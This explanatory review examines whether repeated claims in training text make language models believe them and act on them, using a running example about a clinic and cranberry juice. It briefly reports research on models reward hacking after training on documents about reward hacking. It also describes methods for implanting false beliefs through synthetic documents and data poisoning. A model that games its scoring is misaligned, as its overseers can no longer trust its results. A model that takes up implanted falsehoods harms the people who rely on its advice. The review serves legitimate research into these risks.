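# Repetition in training data and what language models trust and do under pressure

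## The claim that repetition leads to trust and then to action

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. It learns to do this from an enormous collection of writing, in which some statements appear once and others many thousands of times. A common claim is that a model comes to trust the statements repeated most and then acts on them, especially when a task puts it under pressure. The claim is appealing partly because psychology experiments since the 1970s have found that people rate a statement as truer when they have seen or heard it before.

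Suppose that thousands of web pages state that cranberry juice cures a kidney infection, while a few hundred correctly state that the infection needs antibiotics. A clinic uses a model trained on all of these pages to answer messages from patients, and a patient with fever and back pain writes in ten minutes before the pharmacies close. If repetition leads to trust and then to action, as is commonly claimed, the model is at some risk of recommending juice, and the closing time increases that risk.

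### How a model learns and how it reads

A model's training corpus is the text that developers train it on. Software splits the corpus into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of this process, produces a base model, which continues text of any kind. For example, given the opening of a thread on a health forum, it writes more of the thread. Corpus frequency is how often a statement, a wording or a storyline occurs in the corpus.

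In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it further on conversations, people's preferences between answers, and tasks that earn a reward. A model's pretraining prior is what it would expect and do from pretraining alone. The clinic's model might have a pretraining prior that favours juice but, after post-training, still send every patient with a fever to a doctor.

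Unlike training, ordinary use of a finished model leaves its weights unchanged. The prompt consists of the user's message and any instructions and documents that come with it. The model can take into account only what fits in its context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as web search or email, to carry out a task in several steps.

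### Four links in one chain

The strongest version of the claim is that the more often a corpus repeats a statement, the more firmly a model believes it and the more readily the model acts on it, and that pressure strengthens the effect. This combines four claims, and any of them could be false while the others hold.

1. Frequent text becomes probable output. After the words "the best cure for a kidney infection is", a model that met the juice claim thousands of times gives "cranberry juice" a higher probability than a model that met it twice. To refute this, one would train two models on corpora that differ only in how often the claim occurs, and find the same probability in both.

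2. Probable content is believed, and held with confidence. A good predictor of web text should expect juice after "my grandmother always swore by", whatever it would tell a patient. The link fails if a model completes such sentences readily but answers "antibiotics" to a direct question and plans treatment around antibiotics. The part about confidence fails separately, if certainty turns out to follow something other than frequency. The apparent reliability of the sources is one candidate.

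3. Belief shapes action. Here the refuting observation would be a pair of agents, one with the belief in juice and one without, that give patients the same advice.

4. Pressure strengthens the effect. Pressure means features of a task, such as deadlines, losses or threats of replacement, that raise the cost of behaving well. The link fails if repetition makes no more difference to behaviour under a deadline than it does without one.

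The claim about pressure is the easiest of these to test badly, because it concerns a difference between differences. Let *A* be the share of runs in which the agent recommends juice. The claim requires that

*A*(frequent, deadline) − *A*(rare, deadline) > *A*(frequent, calm) − *A*(rare, calm).

Suppose the agent whose corpus repeated the remedy recommends juice in 10% of calm runs and 30% of hurried ones, and the agent whose corpus rarely mentioned it does so in 0% and 20%. The deadline raises the rate of this harmful recommendation by 20 points for both agents. Repetition raises it by 10 points both with and without the deadline, so the deadline does not strengthen the effect of repetition. An experiment that shows models behaving worse under a deadline, but does not compare corpora, does not test the link between repetition and behavior under pressure.

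Training text may also affect behaviour without changing what a model believes. Hu, Wright and colleagues reported in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* that documents which merely discussed a model's tendency to exploit flaws in its scoring could raise or lower that behaviour. The hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment extends this idea to bad behaviour by AI systems in general. Such a result connects text to action, but it does not establish that the text changed the model's beliefs or that those beliefs changed its actions.

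### What "belief" and "trust" can mean for a model

Nobody needs to settle whether a model has convictions in order to test any of this. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, write that a model believes a fact when it "behaves as if it does", and most experimental work takes a similar line. The difficulty is to say which behaviour counts. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, propose three measures of what they call belief depth:

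- Generality is whether the model uses the claim in tasks that never mention it. One might ask the clinic's model to estimate how many courses of antibiotics the clinic should stock.
- Robustness is whether the claim survives when the model reconsiders it, or when someone argues against it over several turns.
- Internal representation is whether the claim looks like a true statement inside the model. Researchers check this with probes, simple classifiers that they train to separate true from false statements by the model's internal activity.

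The measures can disagree. Slocum and colleagues trained one model on the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used the law to solve physics problems, but called it an error when asked to critique a text that stated it. Asking only one question would have revealed very little about whether the model treated the law as true.

Here, belief means a model's measurable preference for one statement over a rival across wordings and tasks. The term does not imply that the model has experiences. Confidence is how sure the model is of an answer. Researchers can measure it by the probabilities the model assigns, the certainty it states, or how often it gives the same answer when asked again. Trust in a claim is belief plus confidence. A model may well also trust some sources more than others, such as a medical journal in its prompt over a forum post, but that needs to be measured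 separately.

### Synthetic documents as a test

Pretraining a large model from scratch for every claim would cost too much, so researchers often use synthetic document fine-tuning. They train an existing model further on machine-written articles, stories or papers that treat a chosen claim as true.

Slocum and colleagues start with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. A language model then proposes types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, drafts documents of each type, and revises them. The researchers mix 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and train on the mix with the same next-token objective as in pretraining. They also put a marker at the start of each synthetic document. Without the marker and the web pages, the trained model brings up the new "fact" when answering unrelated questions. Sutradhar and Roger vary the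 documents further in register, length, and whether they argue for the claim or mention it in passing. A final edit removes hedging and any allusion to the truth.

This method is better for studying what a belief does once a model has it than for studying the effect of corpus frequency. In the mixture that Slocum and colleagues used, half of all the documents concern a single claim, far more than in any web corpus. The documents also never disagree with each other, whereas pages on the real web do, as with the few hundred about antibiotics. Variety matters as well as quantity, since training on paraphrases of one description generalised less well than training on diverse documents. "Repetition" here therefore means presenting a claim in many different documents rather than copying the same sentence many times. Slocum and colleagues also train on these documents after the model has gone through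 post-training, whereas a model usually learns from its corpus before post-training. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has also applied the method to a base model.

### The human finding behind the claim

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, asked people to judge whether each of 60 statements was true or false and how sure they felt. They drew on fields such as politics, sports and the arts, and chose statements that sounded plausible but that few college students would know. One false statement, quoted in *That's just like, your opinion, man*, was "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies". Participants gave ratings on three occasions, two weeks apart, with some statements repeated each time and others not. Ratings rose for the repeated statements, whether true or false, and did not change for the rest.

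Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that a repeated statement is easier to process, and people mistake this ease, called fluency, for a sign of truth. The habit has some basis, since things people have heard before are often true in daily life. Another explanation, which may be compatible with the first, is that repetition strengthens the connections in memory between the ideas in a statement, and people judge its truth by how well those ideas fit together.

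The effect of repetition on perceived truth is reliable but small. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations after correcting for signs of publication bias. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) found that statements seemed truer the more often people saw them, up to 27 times. But in studies that gave participants some cue that a statement was false, Ye and colleagues found that repetition on average made the statement seem less true.

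Knowing the facts seems to protect people somewhat, though not completely, from the effect of repetition. *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), by Fazio and colleagues, challenged the long-held assumption that knowledge protects people. It tested statements whose truth or falsity participants already knew alongside unfamiliar ones, and repetition raised the truth ratings of both. This well-known finding is probably the one that makes the analogy with language models look most worrying, but it is now in some dispute. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) reanalysed the older data and found that they could not settle whether fluency overrides knowledge or the reverse. In a new experiment with 198 people, repetition shifted judgments of true statements by 0.37 standard deviations but those of wildly implausible falsehoods by only 0.17.

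Most of the human research measures how true people rate statements, which covers only part of the claim that repetition leads to trust and then to action. Mikell and Powell (2022), in *Does mere exposure to ideas encourage belief in them?*, point out that a real belief also implies other beliefs and guides decisions. They showed people false statements, such as that no US astronaut had died since the Challenger explosion, in what participants understood to be a true-or-false quiz. Participants' later ratings of statements that followed from these falsehoods, or conflicted with them, shifted in the direction that logic would predict. The shift was about a third as large as when the researchers presented the same falsehoods as facts. This is some evidence of belief, but not of action. As for pressure, Ye and colleagues found no significant difference between studies that gave people five seconds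 or less to judge each statement and studies that let them take their time.

### Why a model need not behave like a person

The obvious counterpart of fluency in a language model is probability, since frequent text is easier for the model to predict. But a base model that expects the juice claim on a health forum isn't making the mistake of a person who takes ease for truth, because its training rewards predicting what people write, including falsehoods. Whether that expectation carries over into an assistant's answers is an open question that the human experiments can't settle. A model might also show something like the illusory truth effect for an unrelated reason. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *CogBias* that human writing reflects human cognitive biases, and that models may pick up the reasoning shortcuts along with the language.

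A deeper problem is that people have one memory, while a model takes in text in two separate ways. Someone who hears the juice claim on Monday still has some memory of it on Thursday. A model stores what it learned in training in its weights, while a prompt affects only the output that the model computes from it. The clinic's agent could encounter the claim both in its training data and in that evening's web search results. Repetition bias, the tendency to favour information that appears more than once in the prompt, is therefore different from any effect of how often a claim appears in the training data. Direct tests of illusory truth in models have mostly repeated statements in the prompt, and *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) found four different patterns in four models.

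False claims planted by fine-tuning can affect a model differently from false claims placed in its prompt. For each false claim, Slocum and colleagues wrote 20 system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, to persuade a model of it, and kept the most effective. The prompted model used the claim in related tasks much as a fine-tuned one did, but often abandoned it when someone argued back. Fine-tuned models mostly kept the claims, except those that contradicted basic knowledge of the world. Sutradhar and Roger gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, false facts in its prompt. It went along with them in 30% of its responses, but did so without naming the prompt as its source in only 8%. The fluency explanation depends on people mistaking the source of a feeling of ease, whereas a model with the claim still in its context window can usually identify where the claim came from.

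Further training can make a model treat facts in its prompt more like facts it was trained on, though. Sutradhar and Roger fine-tuned the same model on documents about thousands of false facts, putting each document's fact in the prompt before it, and then tested the model with new facts in the prompt. With ten thousand training facts, the rate at which it treated a new fact as true on simple questions rose from 9% to 86%. Under repeated push-back, it still abandoned the fact more often than models that had been trained on documents about that fact.

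## How frequency in the training text becomes probability

The link from frequency to probability has the strongest support of the four links in the chain, and in a simple case it follows from arithmetic. Deciding what to count is harder. Fifty copies of one page about cranberry juice do not have the same effect as fifty pages by different people, and the same claim can be probable or improbable depending on the text that comes before it.

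### Why training reproduces the counts

Pretraining scores each prediction by its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Trott also calls this surprisal in *How a model got its weights*, because it is large when the model gave the token a low probability. With natural logarithms, a token given a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the loss, and one given 1% adds 4.61. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss over the corpus.

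Suppose the words "the best cure for a kidney infection is" occur *n* times in the corpus, and continuation *y* follows them *n_y* times. If the model gives *y* the probability *p_y*, its total loss at this point is

*L* = −Σ *n_y* log *p_y*,

where the probabilities must sum to 1. To find the minimum under that constraint, add the term λ(Σ *p_y* − 1) and set the derivative for each *p_y* to zero. This gives −*n_y*/*p_y* + λ = 0, or *p_y* = *n_y*/λ. Because the probabilities sum to 1 and the counts sum to *n*, λ must equal *n*, and so

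*p_y* = *n_y*/*n*.

The loss is lowest when the probability of each continuation equals its share of the occurrences. If juice follows 900 times and antibiotics 100 times, the best split is 90/10, with a total loss of about 325. A model that gave juice 99% would have a loss of about 470, because each of the 100 mentions of antibiotics would add so much to it. Pretraining alone therefore does not push a model to exaggerate a majority.

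Older language models computed this fraction directly. In Trott's example, the probability of "iguana" after "that" is the number of times "that iguana" occurs divided by the number of times "that" occurs. Counting fails for longer contexts because most sentences never recur word for word. A neural network represents similar strings in similar ways, so it can make predictions for strings that were not in its training text. The fraction is then a target for the network's predictions, with counts pooled over contexts that the network treats as alike. A network with limited capacity may miss the target, especially for rare facts.

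### Frequency given the context

The fraction *n_y*/*n* is calculated within one context, not over the whole corpus. Suppose 900 of 1,000 pages on kidney infections recommend juice and the other 100 recommend antibiotics. If 80 of the 1,000 are fact-checking pages and most of those recommend antibiotics, the fraction for antibiotics is over a half in the fact-checking context but only a tenth across all the pages.

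| Pages | Juice | Antibiotics | Best probability for juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 8 | 72 | 10% |
| All others | 892 | 28 | 97% |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 90% |

A model that ignored the type of page would do best by predicting 90% on every page, with an average loss of 0.33 per page. A model that can recognise a fact-checking page from its opening lines reduces the average to 0.15. Because making this distinction lowers the loss, a capable model learns that forum posts recommend juice and fact-checkers recommend antibiotics. The overall majority determines the prediction only where the preceding text gives no clue.

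This considerably weakens the common claim. The clinic model's predictions after a patient's message depend on which pages the message resembles, and post-training then changes the answer. The formula also counts wordings regardless of what their writers meant. A page that reads "it is a myth that the best cure for a kidney infection is cranberry juice" adds to the count for juice after "the best cure for a kidney infection is", though a model that takes "it is a myth that" into account can distinguish the myth from the recommendation.

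When only frequency in the training text distinguishes a true answer from a consistent false one, small models favor the more frequent answer. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) found that they preferred the false answer in 72% of comparisons when it made up 60% of the examples. This does not show whether the preference amounts to belief.

### How a majority becomes the only answer

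A probability is not yet an answer. Software chooses each token by a procedure called decoding, which usually has a setting called temperature, *T*. It replaces each probability *p_y* with

*q_y* = *p_y*^(1/*T*) / Σ *p_z*^(1/*T*),

where the sum runs over all possible tokens *z*, and then draws a token at random from the new probabilities. At temperature 1 nothing changes. At 0.5 the formula squares each probability, so a 60/40 split becomes 0.36 against 0.16, or about 69/31. At 0.2 it becomes 88/12. At 0 the software always picks the most probable token. If the clinic's model gave juice 60% and antibiotics 40%, a clinic that ran it at temperature 0 would send every patient the same advice, without any change in what the model had learned.

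Post-training can concentrate answers too. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name one member of each of 95 categories and to "pick a word", eight times per prompt, at a requested temperature of 1. Oak made up 95% of all the trees named. On average, the most popular answer made up 63% of the total, but it would have made up 12% if answers were drawn in proportion to how common the words are. The most popular answer was also the most common word in only 14 of the 96 cases. For example, models named potato as a vegetable in 4 of 828 answers, although "potato" is a more common word than "carrot", the most popular answer.

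This counts against raw word frequency as the explanation for a model's output. But the derivation uses a different frequency, how often each word follows a request to name a vegetable, and Parikh did not measure that. The base models Parikh examined already favoured the eventual winners. Among about six leading candidates in each category, they ranked the winner first in 56% to 68% of categories, against 17% by chance. In one model with 32 billion parameters (the weights whose number is the usual measure of a model's size), training on example conversations then raised the share of answers that matched the winner from 23% to 54%, although part of that rise came from learning to answer questions at all.

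The temperature setting is also less reliable than the formula suggests. When Parikh requested temperature 0 from the models' providers, 47 of the 105 models still gave answers that varied as much as before.

### From common words to particular facts

A model learns these frequencies in stages. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared counts from the training text with the word predictions of 1,418 snapshots, taken during the training of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Early in training, predictions followed the frequency of single words. Later they followed the frequency of two-word sequences, and then of sequences of up to five words. Trott gives the intuitive explanation that before a model has learned anything about the language, it predicts best by favoring words like "the".

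Raw word frequency loses most, but not all, of its influence during training. At its peak, a regression on three measures (a word's frequency, the frequency of the five-word sequence, and the word's similarity in meaning to its context) explained 86% to 98% of the variation in the models' predictions. By the end of training, it explained little more than half for the largest models, which suggests that they had learned patterns too complex for these measures to capture. Even then, models gave common words somewhat more probability than the five-word sequences warranted. Larger models moved further from raw frequency than smaller ones, but all the models tested were much smaller than today's leading systems.

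A similar progression occurs in a task that has right answers. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) followed four models as they learned to compare two named things. All four first relied on a rule of thumb based on frequency, then on one based on position. The models with 1 and 7 billion parameters kept using position. The 13-billion model switched to a correct method after about a trillion tokens of training, and the 32-billion model did so after 400 billion tokens.

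Frequency also affects how a model represents facts internally. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) studies relations such as the one between musicians and their instruments. For some relations, a single linear transformation, which multiplies by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector, can turn the model's representation of nearly any subject, such as a musician, into its representation of the right answer, such as the musician's instrument. The researchers tested each transformation by using it to edit a representation so that the model would predict, for example, that Miles Davis played the guitar instead of the trumpet. They counted a relation as almost perfectly linear when such edits worked more than 90% of the time.

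Relations reached that level once their pairs of terms had appeared together an average of about 1,100 times for GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, 2,000 times for OLMo-7B and 4,400 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. The timing of these occurrences in training made no difference. The thresholds apply to a tidy internal format, and models can recall facts after far fewer exposures. With a few examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B matched stars to their constellations with 84% accuracy, although the average star and constellation had appeared together only about 21 times. The edits worked only 44% of the time for that relation.

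### How many exposures a fact needs

No single number of repetitions is enough for a model to learn any fact. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) argues that learning a fact may not be all-or-nothing, and that researchers should instead plot how well a model recalls facts against how often they appear in its training data. The height and steepness of that curve vary with the model's size, the rest of the corpus and the form in which the fact appears.

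Early evidence came from correlations. Kandpal and colleagues found in 2023 that models answered factual questions more accurately when more training documents mentioned the person or thing in question. Razeghi and colleagues had reported in 2022 that, on certain tasks, models did better on examples that contained commoner terms. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, brought frequency and model size together. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real, accurate and relevant. For 16 of the models, which had 1 to 405 billion parameters, they fitted

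quality = σ(α log₁₀ *P* + β log₁₀ *S* + γ).

Here *P* is the number of parameters, *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic, γ is a constant, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The estimates were 1.48 for α and 0.46 for β, so a tenfold increase in the literature on a topic went with about the same improvement as doubling the model's size.

Larger models also recalled more obscure papers. The papers that Llama 3.1 recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations for the version with 8 billion parameters and 806 for the version with 405 billion. Even the best performer, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million published works, but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. Smith and colleagues had no access to the training corpora, so they used the number of published works as a stand-in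 for frequency in the training data. They point out that a causal test would have to vary frequency directly.

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and varied the biographies' share of the mixture. Each biography gave a birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject and employer. When biographies made up 20% of the mixture, a model with 70 million parameters recalled almost none of these details, even after about 3,000 exposures to each person. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on four times as many biographies, also recalled almost none after about 200 exposures to each person. With a larger share of biographies or a larger model, recall rose abruptly from near zero to well over half.

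The explanation that Gu and colleagues offer is that a model has limited capacity and gains most by spending it where it reduces the loss most. While a small model still has much to learn about ordinary web text, a rarely needed birthplace isn't worth the space. Their theory predicts a minimum frequency for learning a fact,

*f* ∝ 1/*M*^(α+1),

where *M* is the model's capacity and α now describes how quickly its loss on web text falls as capacity grows. In their experiments, the minimum fell with model size to the power of about 1.15. A model ten times larger could therefore learn facts about fourteen times rarer.

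This theory treats frequency as a share of the training text, so it makes the odd prediction that removing some facts can help a model learn the rest. Gu and colleagues confirmed this with a 410-million-parameter model. Its accuracy rose from near zero to 37% when they removed half of the biographies, because each remaining person then took up a larger share of the mixture. For the same reason, a small model might learn nothing from a thousand pages about juice if the rest of the corpus is large enough.

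More repetition can still make up for a smaller model when that model has capacity left. *Octen-WebGR* (2026) trained models to produce the address of the web page that answers a query. After 16 exposures to each pair of query and page, a model with 0.6 billion parameters ranked the right page first for 67.4% of the pairs. A model with 14 billion parameters reached 64.3% after two exposures. The smaller model was far from full, having stored only 0.19 bits per parameter after two exposures.

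How often a person or place appeared in a model's earlier training text also affects whether the model can later learn new facts about them. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), this frequency was the strongest predictor of whether a model acquired or kept an updated fact during continued pretraining on new documents. Models learned little or nothing about rare people and places. They learned updates about common ones in the first passes through the documents, then lost them as training continued.

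### Memorised wording and usable facts

Much of the research on repetition measures memorisation, the ability to reproduce training text word for word. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2022 that memorisation rises with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 10 copies to 100 adds about as much as going from 1 to 10. They also found that larger models memorise more.

Later work added a second factor, the complexity of the text. In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) gave models 32 tokens from a training passage and counted how many edits would turn the models' continuation into the real next 64 tokens. They measured complexity by compressing each passage with an ordinary file compressor and dividing the compressed length by the original length. Simple, repetitive strings needed fewer repeats to be memorised, and memorisation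 varied roughly logarithmically with both the number of repeats and complexity.

In the same experiments, models memorised some complex passages after a single exposure. Many of these passages seemed to be missing at one point in training and reappeared later, though the model had not been trained on them again. Adding random noise to the weights could also bring them back. Repeated passages still made up most of what the models memorised.

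Word-for-word memory is a poor guide to whether a model can use a fact. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compared training on one repeated sentence with training on restatements, questions and implications of the same fact. Models trained on the repeated sentence often gave answers that were only approximately right, and they scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient marking than under strict marking. With varied examples, the gap was only 3 or 4 points. The difference appeared on questions that required a model to apply the fact, combine it with others, or reason about what would follow if it were different.

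A model learns a fact together with the contexts it appears in. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), a model that had seen facts only as plain statements could not produce any of them exactly when the prompt was in list form. It could produce 38% when 5% of the facts in training, none of them among those tested, appeared in lists and other request forms. Using that 5% for more paraphrased statements instead raised the figure only to 0.3%. How often the training text contains the form of a request therefore matters, as well as how often it contains the fact.

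Studies disagreed for some time about whether paraphrases teach models more than exact copies. Allen-Zhu and Li reported that paraphrasing raised the recall of biographical facts from 9.7% to 96.6%, while Chang and colleagues found that it made models learn facts less well. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) trace the disagreement to batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update to its weights. They inserted 36 unfamiliar documents, including legal opinions and medical case reports, into training 100 times. With small batches, models improved for about 20 exposures to exact copies, then got sharply worse as they overfitted to the exact wording. Adding nine paraphrases extended the improvement to about 40 exposures. With large batches, which developers normally use for pretraining, paraphrases add little because each batch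 contains enough other text to prevent the overfitting.

Rewriting the content more thoroughly helped even with large batches. Lee and colleagues turned the documents into blog posts, textbook chapters and question-and-answer pages while keeping the total amount of text the same. When they resumed the original pretraining of a 7-billion-parameter model, its accuracy on multiple-choice questions that required inference was 42% with either exact copies or paraphrases and 51% with the rewritten material alone. Recall of explicit facts also improved, from 37% to 42%, even though the rewritten versions contained the tested phrases less often. A 1-billion-parameter model showed little of the benefit, which grew with model size.

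These results suggest that the number of copies is the wrong measure of how well a model will learn a popular claim. A widespread belief about cranberry juice appears in recipes, anecdotes, forum arguments and explanations of how the juice is supposed to work, so the text about it is probably much more like the rewritten material than like a repeated sentence.

### What deduplication removes

Developers also alter the counts before training starts by removing repeated text from the corpus. This deduplication has become standard practice, partly because it reduces memorisation. In 2022, a group led by Katherine Lee showed that removing repeated passages cut word-for-word memorisation about tenfold, as *Merlin* (2026) recounts. The same group found that exact duplicates made up 6.7% of one web corpus and 18.6% of a news corpus.

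*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a current procedure:

1. Software computes a short code, called a hash, from the content of each document. Identical documents have identical codes, and it deletes the extras.
2. It breaks each remaining document into overlapping runs of tokens and condenses them into a signature by a method called MinHash. Documents that share many runs tend to have similar signatures, so the software needs to compare only those likely to match.
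3. For each likely pair, it counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that would turn one document into the other. If the two are close enough, it keeps the one from the preferred source or of higher quality.

The second step approximates the Jaccard similarity of two documents, which is the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs in the two combined. Two copies of a press release about cranberry juice might share 950 of 1,000 runs and score 0.95, so one is removed. Two forum posts in which strangers recommend juice might share 10 of 1,000, so both are kept even though they make the same claim. Deduplication therefore reduces the influence of copied text much more than that of popular claims.

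Semantic deduplication looks for documents with similar meanings. *FOLD* (2026) explains that it complements the matching of overlapping text, which has a different goal. The distinction may matter more as models improve. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) reports that differently worded documents with the same meaning push the weights of more capable models in the same direction, as exact copies would. A large model may therefore be affected by many duplicates in a corpus that has none for a small model. Shilov and colleagues estimated in 2024 that each near-copy left in the corpus contributes about 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy.

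Researchers who want to know how often a claim appeared in a model's training text can use search tools to count exact occurrences of a sentence in some public corpora. These searches miss reprints with a different quotation mark or line break, so *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) treats the counts as a minimum. Including other wordings of the claim would raise the count further.

After removing duplicates, developers often put some repetition back on purpose. *K2-V2* (2025) describes an openly documented model whose developers removed about 17% of its documents as exact duplicates, then removed near-duplicates as well. A main reason was to control which material they repeated, instead of accepting whatever repetition the web contained. A developer who did the same for the clinic's model could show it a medical textbook five times and each forum post about juice only once.

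## Whether a model comes to believe what it has read often

A model that gives "cranberry juice" a high probability may only be predicting what people write. For that preference to count as belief, it has to hold across different wordings and carry over into tasks that depend on it. Experiments that train models on known amounts of false text show that repetition can produce beliefs in this sense. The strength of these beliefs depends a lot on the rest of the training text, especially how often it states the opposite.

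### Measuring a preference between two answers

Researchers usually compare the probabilities that a model gives to a true and a false answer after the same prompt:

Δ = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false).

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is the sum of theirs. A positive Δ means that the model gives the true answer a higher probability than the false one. If the clinic's model gave "antibiotics" 20% and "cranberry juice" 60%, Δ would be ln 0.2 − ln 0.6 = −1.10, which means juice is three times as probable. Δ doesn't include the other 20%, which might go to answers such as "rest" or "see a doctor". It also tends to favour shorter answers, because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. Some researchers therefore use the average per token instead of the sum.

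Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, used this log-likelihood preference to track models as they trained on more and more falsehoods. They drew well-known facts from a collection that psychologists have used to study the illusory truth effect, and added others from mathematics, chemistry and translation. They paired each fact with a plausible false version, such as that the fastest animal is the tiger rather than the cheetah. They wrote both versions in the styles of social media, encyclopedias, news, forums and academic papers. They then continued pretraining four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on text about 52 of the facts, and varied the share of false versions.

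| Share of false versions in the training text | Cases in which the false version won |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | Above 55%, up to about 64% |

The share of ambiguous answers, which matched neither version, mostly stayed between 25% and 35%, so the false answers replaced correct ones. If about 30% of answers were ambiguous when half the text was false, then about 40% were correct and 30% were false, which means the models' original pretraining gave the truth only a modest lead.

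Somewhat surprisingly, the models shifted more on concrete facts that are common in ordinary text than on specialised ones, so heavy exposure to the truth in the original pretraining did not prevent this. The models also tended to change little for long periods and then jump. When all the text was false, a visible shift came after about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps.

Churina and colleagues' other tests give mixed evidence that the models believed the false answers. Up to about 300 training steps, models could justify a false answer coherently, for example by explaining a wrong atomic number for helium with a matching number of protons. After 1,000 steps they still gave the false answers, but their justifications broke down into loops and fragments. Their scores on a test of common sense also fell much further than those of models given extra training without false statements. When the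 researchers asked in Russian about facts the models had read in English, the models also gave fewer correct answers, but more of the answers that replaced them were ambiguous, so the preference for the false answers was partly tied to the language of the training text.

The most important limitation is that the training text contained only statements about the tested facts, so a share of 50% meant half of all the text used in this training. On the real web, pages about kidney infections are a tiny part of the whole, even if most of them recommend juice. The experiment shows what happens when true and false versions compete and nearly every update to the weights concerns them, but it does not show that the same ratio would have the same effect within a normal corpus.

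### False answers that go no further

Even a very strong preference for a false answer may have little effect on anything else. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each false capital. When tested directly, the models preferred the false capital in 96% to 100% of cases.

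The researchers then used the same models in a guessing game that the training text never mentioned. A simple program has eight cards, each naming a city, including the true capital and the false one. It asks the model seven yes-or-no questions about whether the capital is among four listed cities, then picks the card that best fits the answers. A model that consistently acted on the false capital would lead the program to the false card almost every time. The program picked that card in 3% to 21% of games, only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with models trained on the true capitals.

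The program can correct for one wrong answer in seven, which hides part of the effect, but the gap also appears in single answers. When a question separated the true capital from the false one, the smallest model's answer fit the false capital 42% of the time, compared with 27% to 29% for models trained on the truth.

A model can also keep giving the correct answer after its preference for that answer has nearly disappeared. After 500 false statements per capital, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but its average preference in those cases had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15 per token. Per token, the true capital had gone from about a hundred million times as likely as the false one to 1.16 times as likely. In the other 18 cases, the preference had moved by a similar amount and ended at 0.30 in favour of the false capital. A score that records only which answer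 is ahead would show no change in the first group and a complete reversal in the second. Some of the abrupt flips that Churina and colleagues saw may come from this kind of scoring.

These results seem to conflict with those of Slocum and colleagues, whose models did use implanted claims in related tasks. A likely reason is that Tian and Rizoiu built their statements about capitals from templates, whereas Slocum and colleagues used many types of document. The latter also found that more varied documents made little difference on direct questions but greatly improved performance on tasks that required a model to reason from the claim. Repeating a claim in similar sentences may therefore be enough to teach a model to answer direct questions about it, but the model may need to see the claim in many different contexts before it believes it fully enough to use it in reasoning.

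Tian and Rizoiu found a more worrying pattern with real posts. In January 2020, Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police said that 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, 24 of whom had been charged over deliberately lit fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on 100 misleading passages, which made up 1.76% of the training text, and prompted it for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. Fifteen of its 36 answers contained the claim that there had been arson arrests, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Thirteen of those 15 answers were responses to prompts that did not mention arson.

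The models often repeated the story about arrests without the false number. In a further test, misleading wording about arrests led them to repeat the story even when the posts gave the correct figure of 24. The numbers are small, and the three training runs varied widely, asserting the story in 2, 5 and 8 of 12 answers each. Still, this is evidence that models can pick up a false story that makes up less than 2% of the training text. An audit that asked only how many people the police had arrested would miss many of these cases.

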